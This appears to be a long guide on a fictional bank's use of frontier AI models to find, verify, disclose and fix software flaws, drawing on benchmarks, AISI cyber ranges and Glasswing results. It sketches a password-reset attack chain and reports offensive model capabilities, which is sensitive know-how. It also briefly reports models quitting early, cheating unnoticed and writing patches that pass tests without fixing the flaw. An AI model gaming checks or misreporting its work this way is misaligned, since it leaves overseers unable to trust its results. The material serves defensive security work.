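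The rough fix also helps find duplicates. If it stops nine other scripts, all ten reports probably share a cause, and Larkfield counts them as one flaw. Reviewers then compare the remaining reports with the bank's list of known flaws and its suppliers' recent patches. VulnCheck, a security company, checked Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and noticed several whose patches seem to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaws.

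A flaw that can be exploited in the copy may be harmless in the bank's live system. The reviewer lists what the attack needs, such as an ordinary login and a page that anyone on the internet can reach, and checks each item against the live settings without attacking the live service. This can be slow. When AISI tested its own research platform, reading the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports rated high or critical, but many described deliberate design choices or problems that other code already handled. This method took the most staff time because only experienced engineers who knew the code could identify those reports.

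Finally, a payment engineer and a member of the fraud team write down what the flaw could do to a service, in words a director would understand. "Any customer can take money from any other customer, up to the daily limit, and we would find out the next morning" is more useful to the bank than "Missing authorisation check, severity 6.5", because it makes clear what is at stake.

Of Larkfield's 400 candidates, 150 fail to reproduce, 40 duplicate other reports and 90 are real mistakes that the live configuration blocks. The remaining 120 are confirmed. Larkfield keeps the 90 on file and records which control blocks each one, because an administrator might switch that control off next year.

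### How minor flaws combine

Suppose three of the confirmed findings look trivial. The login page gives one error message for a wrong password and another for a customer number that doesn't exist, so a stranger can learn which numbers are real. The password-reset page accepts a six-digit code for ten minutes, and only a limit on guesses from each internet address stops an attacker from trying every code. The service accepts whatever address a request gives as its source, without checking it.

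A thief could use the first flaw to find a customer and then request a password reset. The thief could avoid the limit by claiming a new address with every guess. At 500 guesses a second, the thief could try 300,000 of the million possible codes before the real one expired, which gives a 30% chance of taking over the account. Three resets would raise the chance to about 66%.

A severity score normally rates a flaw by what it does alone. The error message loses no money and the false address breaks nothing, so both get low scores. Firms told the FCA that they now focus more on the disruption an attack path could cause and less on the ratings of separate flaws. Crisanto and colleagues think frontier models differ from other AI used in cyberattacks mainly in their ability to find flaws and chain them into working exploits.

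People find chains of flaws hard to spot. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed the five-step attack on its platform, although its engineers could follow the path once they saw it. The number of possible combinations adds to the difficulty, as Larkfield's 120 confirmed flaws form 7,140 pairs and 280,840 sets of three.

Larkfield therefore gives the list to the model in a later run and asks for ways to take money or read another customer's records. The list includes the 90 blocked flaws because one flaw may switch off the control that blocks another. A reviewer runs each proposed path from start to finish on a clean copy. Each flaw then gets the rating of the worst confirmed path it belongs to, so the error message moves from the bottom of the list to near the top.

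### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of existing flaws that the model finds. A model that reports one real flaw and misses many others has perfect precision but very low recall. Flagging every line of code would give perfect recall, but with so many false reports that the results would be useless.

The "true positive rate" that Anthropic (2026) publishes for its open-source work measures precision. The term can mislead because statisticians normally use it for recall.

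A bank can measure precision by checking the reports, but it can't measure recall directly, because it doesn't know how many flaws its software contains. Seeded flaws give the bank a known total to measure against. Before the trial, an engineer from outside the test team plants 40 flaws in the copy, confirms that each one works and keeps the list where neither the testers nor the model can read it. The seeded code stays in a separate repository so nobody can install it on the live service by mistake.

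The model finds 30 of the 40 flaws, a recall of 75%. With so few flaws, chance affects the result, and the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%. This is the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples. Recall also differs widely between types of flaw, which the total doesn't show.

| Seeded flaws | Planted | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
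| Missing checks in one file | 15 | 14 | 93% | 70% to 99% |
| Wrong settings | 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| Old flaws from the bank's own records, put back | 10 | 6 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Chains of three or more steps | 5 | 2 | 40% | 12% to 77% |

Larkfield most wants to know about chains, but five seeded chains are too few to learn much from. Next time it should seed more chains and fewer missing checks.

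Reviewers confirm 120 of the other 400 candidates, a precision of 30%. Larkfield excludes the seeded flaws from this figure because they would inflate it, and because nobody has to investigate flaws that are already on a list.

At two hours each, checking 400 candidates takes 800 hours, or 6 hours 40 minutes for every confirmed flaw. Larkfield's two payment engineers have about 975 hours between them over three months, which would leave only 175 hours for repairs. The bank could have anticipated this by first checking 50 candidates chosen at random. If 15 had been real, it would have known after 100 hours that precision, the share of candidates that are real flaws, was probably between 19% and 44%.

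A second model can filter the reports before people read them, as AISI's did in some cases. Suppose a filter rejects 220 of Larkfield's candidates, 12 of which are real. Reviewers then read the other 180 and confirm 108, so precision doubles to 60% and the work falls to 360 hours. That is a worthwhile trade unless one of the 12 lost findings could have formed part of a theft. Larkfield should have a person read a random sample of the rejected reports and every report that touches payments, whether or not the filter rejects it.

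### Why seeded flaws may be too easy

Engineers who plant flaws tend to choose mistakes they understand. A planted flaw often sits in a single file, resembles a textbook example and looks slightly out of place beside older code. The real flaws that remain in a bank's software have gone undetected through years of scanning and review, so they are likely to be harder to find. The consultancy Booz Allen makes the same distinction in its index of models' attacking ability, treating the discovery of new flaws as a harder test than finding planted ones.

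Reintroducing flaws that the bank has already fixed makes the seeded flaws more realistic, because real programmers made those mistakes. The sample is still biased towards flaws that people managed to find.

Human testers provide a second estimate of the model's recall. Suppose a team works on the same copy without seeing the model's results and confirms 30 real flaws, 18 of which are also among the model's 120. The model has then found 60% of the flaws the testers found, compared with 75% of the seeds. If its recall is 75%, its 120 confirmed flaws imply a total of 160, so it missed 40. If its recall is 60%, the total is 200 and it missed 80. Even 60% is probably too high, because people and models are both more likely to find the easy flaws.

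### Making the comparison fair

A long list of confirmed flaws doesn't prove that the bank needed a frontier model, because its existing scanner or a good testing firm might have found most of them. Larkfield gives the model, the scanner and the firm the same copy, documents and seeded flaws, and the same reviewers judge the reports without knowing who or what wrote them.

Each method also gets the same budget, which must include people's time. Larkfield's ten runs cost at most £2,000 in model fees, but 800 hours of review at £70 an hour adds £56,000. A fair comparison therefore gives each method £58,000. That would pay for about 48 days of human testing at £1,200 a day, if the testers' reports needed no checking. A budget based on model fees alone would pay for less than two days, which would skew the comparison in the model's favour. For the scanner, which Larkfield already owns, most of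 the money would pay for engineers to work through its alerts.

Repeated runs are necessary because a model can take a different route each time. If a single run has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, three runs have a 66% chance and ten have a 97% chance. Larkfield counts how many of its ten runs found each flaw. If many flaws turn up only once, further runs would probably find more. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that applies a similar idea to model tests. It adds runs where results are uncertain and stops where they have settled.

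The spending limit also affects the result. AISI has found that raising the cap on computing changes how capable a model appears, so a comparison between two models means little if one had twice the budget. Larkfield plots confirmed flaws against money spent. If the line is still rising when the money runs out, the result depends as much on the budget as on the model.

### What ExploitGym measured

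*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) introduced the benchmark that OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the engine that runs web code in Chrome) and in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. To succeed, it had to run unauthorized code and read a hidden string of characters. It had one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit.

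Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). The testers had switched off standard protections in the target software, such as the random placement of programs in memory. When they repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Many exploits that work on an unprotected copy will fail on a protected system, which supports the reviewer's check against the live configuration.

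Several other results are useful to a bank:

- Mythos Preview captured the hidden string 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it had used a different flaw from the one it was given. Reviewers need to find out which flaw an exploit uses before anybody writes a patch.
- Mythos Preview alone solved 56 tasks and GPT-5.5 alone solved 26, with 91 in common. A second model can therefore add findings even if it is weaker overall.
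- Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours. An eight-hour run may be a waste on one model and too short for another.
- With OpenAI's normal safety filters on, every GPT-5.5 attempt failed, and the filters blocked 88.2% before the agent had used a single tool. A bank should therefore check that its reduced safeguards are on before it starts.

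Wang and colleagues note that some of the flaws in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown. For banks, the choice of flaws is a bigger limitation. ExploitGym concentrates on errors in how programs handle memory, but a payment service can debit the wrong customer without any such error. ExploitGym also gives the model the flaw, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one.

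These figures are from mid-2026. Across all the experiments, including some six-hour runs, models solved 239 of the tasks. By July, only 198 tasks remained unsolved by any model. Although the conditions differed, a bank should not plan around the May scores. Irregular later tested models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, which is closer to a bank's problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" class.

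### AISI's simulated networks

A cyber range tests a whole attack instead of one flaw. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, and Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. At that rate, a tester who ran the model only once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail.

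| Range | Model | Solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | The same newer version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
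| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The results for the newer Mythos version come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. As of July, AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The early ranges also contained weaknesses that their designers had added on purpose, so they shared some of the drawbacks of seeded flaws.

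GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in, every time. The network took five months to build, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) ranks it as the institute's hardest range to date. It belongs to a fictional research company and has separate corporate, management and research sections. The models started on an attacker's machine with no login and had to recover a coded form of the password that controls the research section. Along the way they did original security research, testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

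Twelve successes in twelve attempts give 95% confidence that the true success rate is above about 78%, but only for this network under these conditions. Zorz (2026) lists the caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to its warnings. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud login service, no real users and none of the clutter that builds up in old companies' networks.

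The setup error was in a router, and it let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Nobody can tell from these runs how often the models would have succeeded without the error. AISI made this mistake despite five months' work and an NCSC review of the design, so Larkfield could make a similar one. For every serious attack on Larkfield's copy, a network engineer should therefore confirm that the live network would allow each connection the model used.

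In July, Bailey cautioned that success in simulations did not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended real targets. Zero Energy weakens that reassurance about hardened software and settings, but it provides almost no evidence about how models would fare against a bank whose security staff notice an intruder within two hours and cut the connection.

### What Glasswing found

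The largest published collection of results comes from Project Glasswing. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. It thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

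Anthropic reports that its own scans of over 1,000 open-source projects produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of that group by trying to reproduce each flaw and judging its severity again. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. The model had therefore overrated almost a third of the real flaws, so Larkfield's reviewers have good reason to ignore its severity labels.

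Anthropic's 90.6% and Larkfield's 30% can't be compared directly because they count different things. Anthropic's figure covers only reports the model had rated high or critical, which leaves out the other 16,817. It also includes real bugs that Anthropic admits may be in code that attackers can't usually reach, or outside the dangers a project tries to guard against. If Larkfield counted its 90 blocked flaws in the same way, its precision would rise to just over half.

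VulnCheck doubts a later version of the figure, 91.4%. Five months into the project, it counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's ledger, and more that were duplicates or had been withdrawn. It also cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainer received five reports from Mythos. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Five reports are too few to overturn a rate based on 1,752, and maintainers may not have fixed many of the real flaws yet. Still, VulnCheck is right that the people who maintain a program are the best judges of whether a flaw matters. A bank employs the people who maintain its systems, so reviewers should ask them before declaring a finding confirmed.

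### What banks have published

Banks have published very little about what frontier models find in their systems. The only bank mentioned in Anthropic's May update used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which doesn't show how well the model finds software flaws. The FCA reports that experts at some firms reject a substantial proportion of the model's findings and that the genuine ones still strain the teams that fix them, but it gives no numbers. South Korea's interim review also doesn't give the number of flaws its ten firms found.

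Secrecy is partly justified. Bailey told Parliament that information about individual firms' readiness and use of AI tools could not be made public, and banks have good reason not to disclose flaws they haven't fixed. But figures for precision, recall on seeded flaws and hours of review per finding would help an attacker very little. Supervisors could collect them from a dozen banks and publish the range without naming any of them. Until they do, a bank has to rely on its own measurements, since results from browsers and open-source libraries may not apply to a forty-year-old ledger system.

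### What a clean result means

Suppose Larkfield next tests its mortgage system, and the model finds no route to stealing money. Before the trial, the bank's security team put the chance that such a route existed at 50%. It would probably need several steps, and the model missed 60% of the seeded chains. The chance that a route exists and the model missed it is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and the chance that there is no route is 50%. Given the clean result, the chance that a route exists is 30 ÷ (30 + 50), or about 38%. This is a useful reduction from 50%, but still far too high to call the system safe.

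If the model's recall on such attacks were 90%, the same clean result would lower the chance to about 9%. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret without measuring recall.

A report may also be empty because the model stopped trying. In the ExploitGym tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often finished early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. A refusal, a spending limit or a cheat that the overseers missed can also produce an empty report. Larkfield reads the transcripts of runs that report no flaws to see what the model tried, and doesn't count a run as a full search if it ended after 20 minutes of an eight-hour allowance.

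The result also doesn't cover anything outside the test, such as the parts that Larkfield replaced with stand-ins in the payment trial. The report to the board should therefore state the model, the budget, the number of runs, the recall on seeded flaws and everything the bank left out. The bank can defend a claim that the model found no route in ten runs, but not a claim that the system is secure.

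### When to test again

A clean result can go out of date when a newer model is released, even if the bank's software hasn't changed. A company that tested a network like Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would have found no way in, but GPT-6 Astra would have broken in every time. Firefox is a similar example from real software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Only a few browser versions later, Mozilla found 271 with Mythos Preview.

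Larkfield doesn't need to run a full trial of every new model, because newer models are not always better. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The bank can decide whether a trial is worthwhile by first running the new model on the seeded copy. This takes little work because the answers are already known and nobody has to review hundreds of reports. The bank should repeat the trial if the model finds five or six of the ten seeds that its predecessor missed, but can wait if the model finds only one. Larkfield replaces some of the seeds each time, in case the old ones have ended up in a prompt or a set of notes.

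The bank should also test again after a major change to the payment service or its settings. It should do the same when an open-weight model matches the one it used, because attackers can then run the same search without a provider monitoring them. If none of these happens within six months, Larkfield repeats the seeded test with the best model it can get.

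## Protecting, sharing and fixing the findings

At the end of its trial, Larkfield has a file describing 120 confirmed flaws in its payment service, plus 90 that the live settings block. Many entries include a working script for exploiting the flaw. Anyone who stole the file could skip finding the flaws, the hardest part of attacking the bank, so the file needs at least as much protection as the payment service itself.

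### Guarding the list

Larkfield splits the file, putting the descriptions in a restricted register and the scripts on an encrypted computer with no network connection, which two people must unlock together. Each developer sees only the flaws they have to fix. The head of security, the overseers and the reviewers see the whole register, because they need to know how flaws combine. Directors get a plain account of what each attack could do to a service, which is enough to decide on money and staff.

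The bank's ordinary bug tracker is a poor place for this material, because hundreds of employees and contractors may be able to read it. The notes that programmers attach to code changes are also risky. Anyone with access to the code could read a note such as "stop customers debiting other people's accounts" and learn about the flaw before the fix goes live. Larkfield's developers write a reference number instead.

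After the repair, a reviewer runs each script once more on a rebuilt copy to show that it fails. An engineer confirms that the live service is running the corrected version. Larkfield then destroys the script and keeps a harmless test, which tries to move £1 between two invented customers and passes only if the service refuses. If the flaw is in a product that other banks use, even this test could help an attacker, so Larkfield keeps it on the offline computer until the supplier has released a fix and its customers have had time to install it.

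Other copies are harder to destroy. The trial's logs contain the scripts, and nobody can delete those logs before a set date. Backups and frozen machines may also contain the scripts. Larkfield gave the model the whole list of flaws when asking for ways to combine them, and Anthropic keeps prompts for at least 30 days. The bank can't retract the list, so it has good reason to fix the worst flaws within those 30 days.

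### What to give the provider and the supervisor

Anthropic needs nothing more from Larkfield about the flaws. If an engineer asks Anthropic for technical help, the request should not include an exploit, because support staff may store it under different rules from those that apply to prompts sent to the model.

The supervisor needs to know more, but not how to carry out the attacks. If it collected working exploits from 30 banks, it would be a more attractive target than any one of those banks. Larkfield reports how many serious flaws it found, their types, the services at risk, the repair dates and any temporary protection. It explains the worst attacks in a meeting instead of an email.

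The supervisor may later want proof of what the bank knew and when. Larkfield can use a cryptographic hash, like those in Anthropic's public ledger. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document. Anthropic calculates each hash from a record that includes the flaw's description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the exploit. Larkfield gives its supervisor a hash of the register on the day the register is complete. In a dispute, the bank can produce the register and the supervisor can recalculate the hash. A match proves that the register existed on that date and has not changed since, but not that it lists every flaw.

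### Flaws in other people's software

One of the 120 flaws is in an open-source library that many other banks also use to read payment messages. Larkfield can protect itself, but only the library's maintainers can fix the flaw for everyone. The usual approach is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately, gives them a deadline and publishes the details afterwards.

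Larkfield's engineer reproduces the flaw in the latest version of the library, without any of the bank's own code. The engineer then writes to the project's private security address with the affected versions, the smallest message that triggers the flaw and a suggested fix. The engineer leaves out how the flaw could help someone steal from Larkfield.

Anthropic gives maintainers a 90-day disclosure period. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic can add 14 days if the maintainers are making progress, and can change the deadline in extenuating circumstances. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers, its ledger shows only a hash and a date. The ledger adds the flaw's status and severity once the report has gone out, and the project's name and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends.

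If the maintainers don't reply, a coordinator can help reach them. CISA, the US cyber security agency, launched VINCE-NT for this purpose on 17 September, replacing a system that researchers and suppliers had used since 2020 (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

Private reporting is not always available. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German technology site, reports that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many. A public report of a flaw that looks minor on its own could give attackers the step they need to complete an attack path into a bank. The bank should block that path in its own systems before it files the report.

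Ninety days may also be too long now that many people can run the same search. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that somebody else finds the flaw. Over 13 weeks, that becomes 1 − 0.98^13, or about 23%. However, a shorter deadline doesn't give a volunteer project more people to write the fix. Larkfield keeps the 90-day limit but agrees with the maintainers to publish a warning immediately if anyone sees an attack. Once the fix is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so every bank that uses the library should install the fix within days.

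### Whether to warn other banks early

While the maintainers work on a fix, other banks are exposed to a flaw that Larkfield knows about. A warning would let them protect themselves, and a theft at one of them could cost Larkfield money too. But each bank that receives the details could leak them. If Larkfield tells 40 banks and each has a 1% chance of a leak before the fix is ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%.

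Larkfield can often avoid this choice by sharing a protection without revealing the flaw. With the maintainers' agreement, it could advise other banks to reject one rarely used type of payment message until further notice. An attacker might guess that something is wrong with that message type, but would still have to find the flaw. If no such protection exists, Larkfield should tell only the maintainers and the coordinator. If attackers are already using the flaw, secrecy mostly keeps the victims uninformed, so Larkfield should warn everyone it can.

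### Forums for sharing what banks learn

Crisanto and colleagues describe several national arrangements for sharing information about AI-driven cyber risk, but few seem designed to pass on details of a specific unfixed flaw.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England forum | Systemically important UK deposit-takers and market infrastructure firms, the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC | Experience of using frontier AI for defence |
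| CMORG, UK | Banks, insurers, market infrastructure firms and authorities | Voluntary guidance for the whole sector |
| Hong Kong task force | Public and private experts, led by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Threat intelligence |
| Singapore task force | The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Association of Banks in Singapore | Uses of AI in cyber security, and guidance on detecting and responding to attacks |
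| APRA's request, Australia | Organisations with early access to frontier models | Defensive lessons and vulnerability information, with their peers |
| Gold Eagle, US | Federal agencies, critical infrastructure companies and open-source groups | Vulnerability reports and priorities for patching |

The Bank of England publishes the main themes from its forum, which is how a bank as small as Larkfield benefits from it. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) is more open to smaller firms. It issued guidance and held a webinar on frontier AI in June.

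The request from APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, addresses the unfairness of selective access most directly, by asking organisations that got the models early to help those that didn't. But it is only a request, and a bank may hesitate to tell a competitor about its weaknesses. Lessons such as "check whether your password-reset page trusts the address it receives" are easier to share, because they help other banks look for a flaw without revealing who had it.

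### The US clearing house

Gold Eagle is the most ambitious of these arrangements because it handles the flaws themselves. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June, and the White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities from several industries. The Treasury leads the initiative, which aims to reduce duplicate scanning and tell companies what to fix first.

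In August CISA and the Treasury launched Gold Eagle, a tool to identify duplicate vulnerability reports and help check them, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* explains that the tool works within CISA's existing disclosure platform. It could save a great deal of work when 20 banks run similar models on the same software library.

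Participation is voluntary, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) advises banks and payment companies to follow the scheme closely, although the announcement wasn't aimed specifically at them. A bank should get legal advice before submitting anything. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warns that the order doesn't settle whether freedom-of-information law could force the release of submitted flaws, or whether regulators could use them in enforcement. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not explained at launch how it would protect sensitive data.

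Gold Eagle also mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. ClearanceJobs (2026) quotes a commentator who wants it paired with money for repairs and more support for open-source maintainers. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. This seems fair. For now, a bank has good reason to use it for flaws in shared software, but little reason to submit flaws in its own code, because nobody else can fix them.

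### Discovery is outpacing repair

In its September review, the FCA reported that firms were finding vulnerabilities faster than they could respond to them. It listed possible bottlenecks: checking reports, engineers' time, testing patches, approving emergency changes and proving that a flaw is closed. Hiring more developers helps with only some of these. For example, if a bank's change committee meets once a week, a fix written in an hour can still wait days for approval.

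Firms may also need to cut repair times from weeks to days, and in some cases hours, according to CMORG guidance reported in A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The US government already sets such deadlines for flaws that attackers are using. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that CISA added four such flaws to its list on Friday 20 November and gave federal agencies until Monday to deal with them. Few of Larkfield's 120 flaws are that urgent, but the bank should know which ones it could fix over a weekend.

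Anthropic's public ledger provides the best-known figures on the gap between finding and fixing flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November.

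The 4% figure is too low. KIberblick points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched since receiving a report, including the 217. That raises the rate to about 12%. The ledger also omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products after using Mythos. Many of the reports are recent, so maintainers have had little time to respond.

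The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same period. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings, so the rise shows that it counted some flaws more than once. VulnCheck also seems to misread the rise as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first, which would be more worrying than Anthropic's embarrassing double counting.

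Other evidence supports VulnCheck's main complaint, that the reports overwhelm maintainers. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that some of the 3,225 findings it sent directly to maintainers may be false alarms. VulnCheck says curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge nine. Anthropic has trouble keeping up too. By October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

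These figures don't measure how fast a bank can repair its own code, because a bank pays its developers and can set their priorities. But a bank can make the same mistake of celebrating how many flaws it has found. Larkfield's board gets the number of serious flaws still open and the age of the oldest.

### Larkfield's queue

Larkfield's two payment engineers spent most of their three months checking reports, so the bank borrows six developers from other teams to make the repairs. Each developer completes about two and a half fixes a week, including testing and installation, so together they complete about 15. At that rate, they would clear the 120 flaws in eight weeks.

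But suppose testing continues and adds 25 confirmed flaws a week. The backlog then grows by 10 a week and reaches 200 after eight weeks. If the team worked through it in order, a new flaw would wait more than 13 weeks for a fix.

| Choice | Backlog after eight weeks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 200 | The backlog keeps growing |
| Pause testing | 0 | An attacker may find flaws that the bank has stopped looking for |
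| Test one week in four | 50 | Both testing and clearing the backlog take longer |
| Add four developers | 120 | The extra cost only stops the backlog from growing |
| Add ten developers | 0 | They may not know the code, and patch testing may become the bottleneck |
| Rank by service affected | 200 | Minor flaws may wait for months |
| Block attack paths for now | 200 | Blocks can inconvenience customers, and staff may forget to replace them |

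Ranking and blocking reduce the danger fastest, although they don't shorten the queue. Suppose 18 of the 120 flaws belong to confirmed ways of stealing money. The team can fix those in just over a week if it starts with them, but the last of them might wait eight weeks if it works in order of discovery.

Larkfield may not need to fix all 18 at once, because blocking one step stops an attack. In the password-reset attack, for example, the thief relied on a limit that counted guesses by internet address. Larkfield can use the equipment that filters its web traffic to limit guesses per customer instead. An engineer can do this in an afternoon, long before the developers correct the code. But a prankster could then use up a customer's guesses and stop them from resetting their password, so each temporary block has an owner and an expiry date.

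Larkfield blocks the theft routes, fixes those 18 flaws and pauses testing until the backlog falls to 30, which takes six weeks. It then tests one week in four. The pause doesn't apply to new code, because a flaw found before release never reaches customers. Attackers won't pause, but finding more flaws wouldn't stop them while the bank is struggling to fix the ones it already knows about.

The calculation assumes that the developers have no other repairs to make, but suppliers are also sending banks more patches. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own patch numbers to keep growing for some time. If installing suppliers' patches took a third of the team's time, the team would fix only 10 of Larkfield's own flaws a week and need 12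 weeks to clear the 120, even with testing paused.

### Letting the model write the fixes

A bank whose model finds 120 flaws may want the model to fix them too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with reduced safeguards, to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions and the amount of help. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved.

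Few patches succeeded. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that let the program pass the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to change a program's behaviour, hide flaws or add new ones than to fix the known ones.

Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and banks can now use stronger models. A missing ownership check is also much easier to fix than most of those flaws. Larkfield lets the model draft patches, but a developer who knows the code reviews each one and a reviewer tries other versions of the attack against it. The drafts reduce typing more than they reduce the work of judging a fix, so Larkfield doesn't count the model as an extra developer when it plans the queue.

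### When a hurried patch causes an outage

The outages that Bailey feared from faster patching could become a systemic risk, because one firm's outage can disrupt others. Bailey told firms to plan for a lasting increase in patching. UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, drew a similar conclusion from the Bank's July stability report, which pointed to shorter repair times and more disruption.

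Even if each patch has only a 1% chance of causing an outage, 120 patches have about a 70% chance of causing at least one.

Delaying a patch, however, leaves a known flaw open. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Institute of International Finance, a global industry association, which argues that frontier AI shifts the balance towards faster patching, even outside the usual maintenance hours. In the institute's view, people should treat planned downtime as a sign of responsible security, not as an operational failure.

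Which side is right depends on the flaw. Suppose two more weeks of testing would cut the chance of an outage from 5% to 1%, and an outage would cost Larkfield £200,000. The extra testing would save an average of £8,000. If a theft would cost £2 million, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a theft in those two weeks is below 0.4%. The chance is probably higher than that if any customer could exploit the flaw from home, and probably lower if exploiting it requires an administrator's password and a visit to the data centre.

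VulnCheck's figures suggest that most flaws can wait for proper testing. It has tracked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited two. But a working route to customers' money would tempt attackers much more than an average bug in an open-source program, so Larkfield shouldn't assume the same exploitation rate for its 18 worst flaws.

A bank can also make quick patches safer. Larkfield installs each urgent fix for 1% of customers first, watches for failed payments and then extends it to everyone. Its engineers rehearse removing the patch before they install it, and they avoid installing patches on paydays. The bank releases less urgent fixes together once a week, which causes fewer interruptions but makes it harder to tell which fix caused a problem. Supervisors can help by excusing short outages, as South Korea's supervisor has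 done.

### Suppliers with few engineers

Some flaws will stay open however well the bank organises its own repairs, because only a supplier can fix them and some suppliers, the Bank of England noted, have few engineers. Regulators may not be watching these companies closely. Bailey said that some important suppliers may fall below the threshold for the UK's critical third-party regime, even though they serve several sectors.

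Suppose the company that makes Larkfield's fraud-checking module has four engineers and 30 bank customers, and lets every bank test the module. If every bank finds the same ten flaws, the company receives 300 reports. At an hour per report, the four engineers would spend about two weeks reading before they fixed anything. The banks would get their fixes sooner if they agreed, through a user group, to have one bank report for all of them.

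The threat of publication after 90 days is also less useful here. It can push a large software company to act, but a company with four engineers may be unable to work faster, and publication would then expose its customers. Larkfield would do better to send a tested patch with its report, or to join other customers in paying for a contractor. When the contract is up for renewal, the bank can ask for repair deadlines and permission to put its own filter in front of the module.

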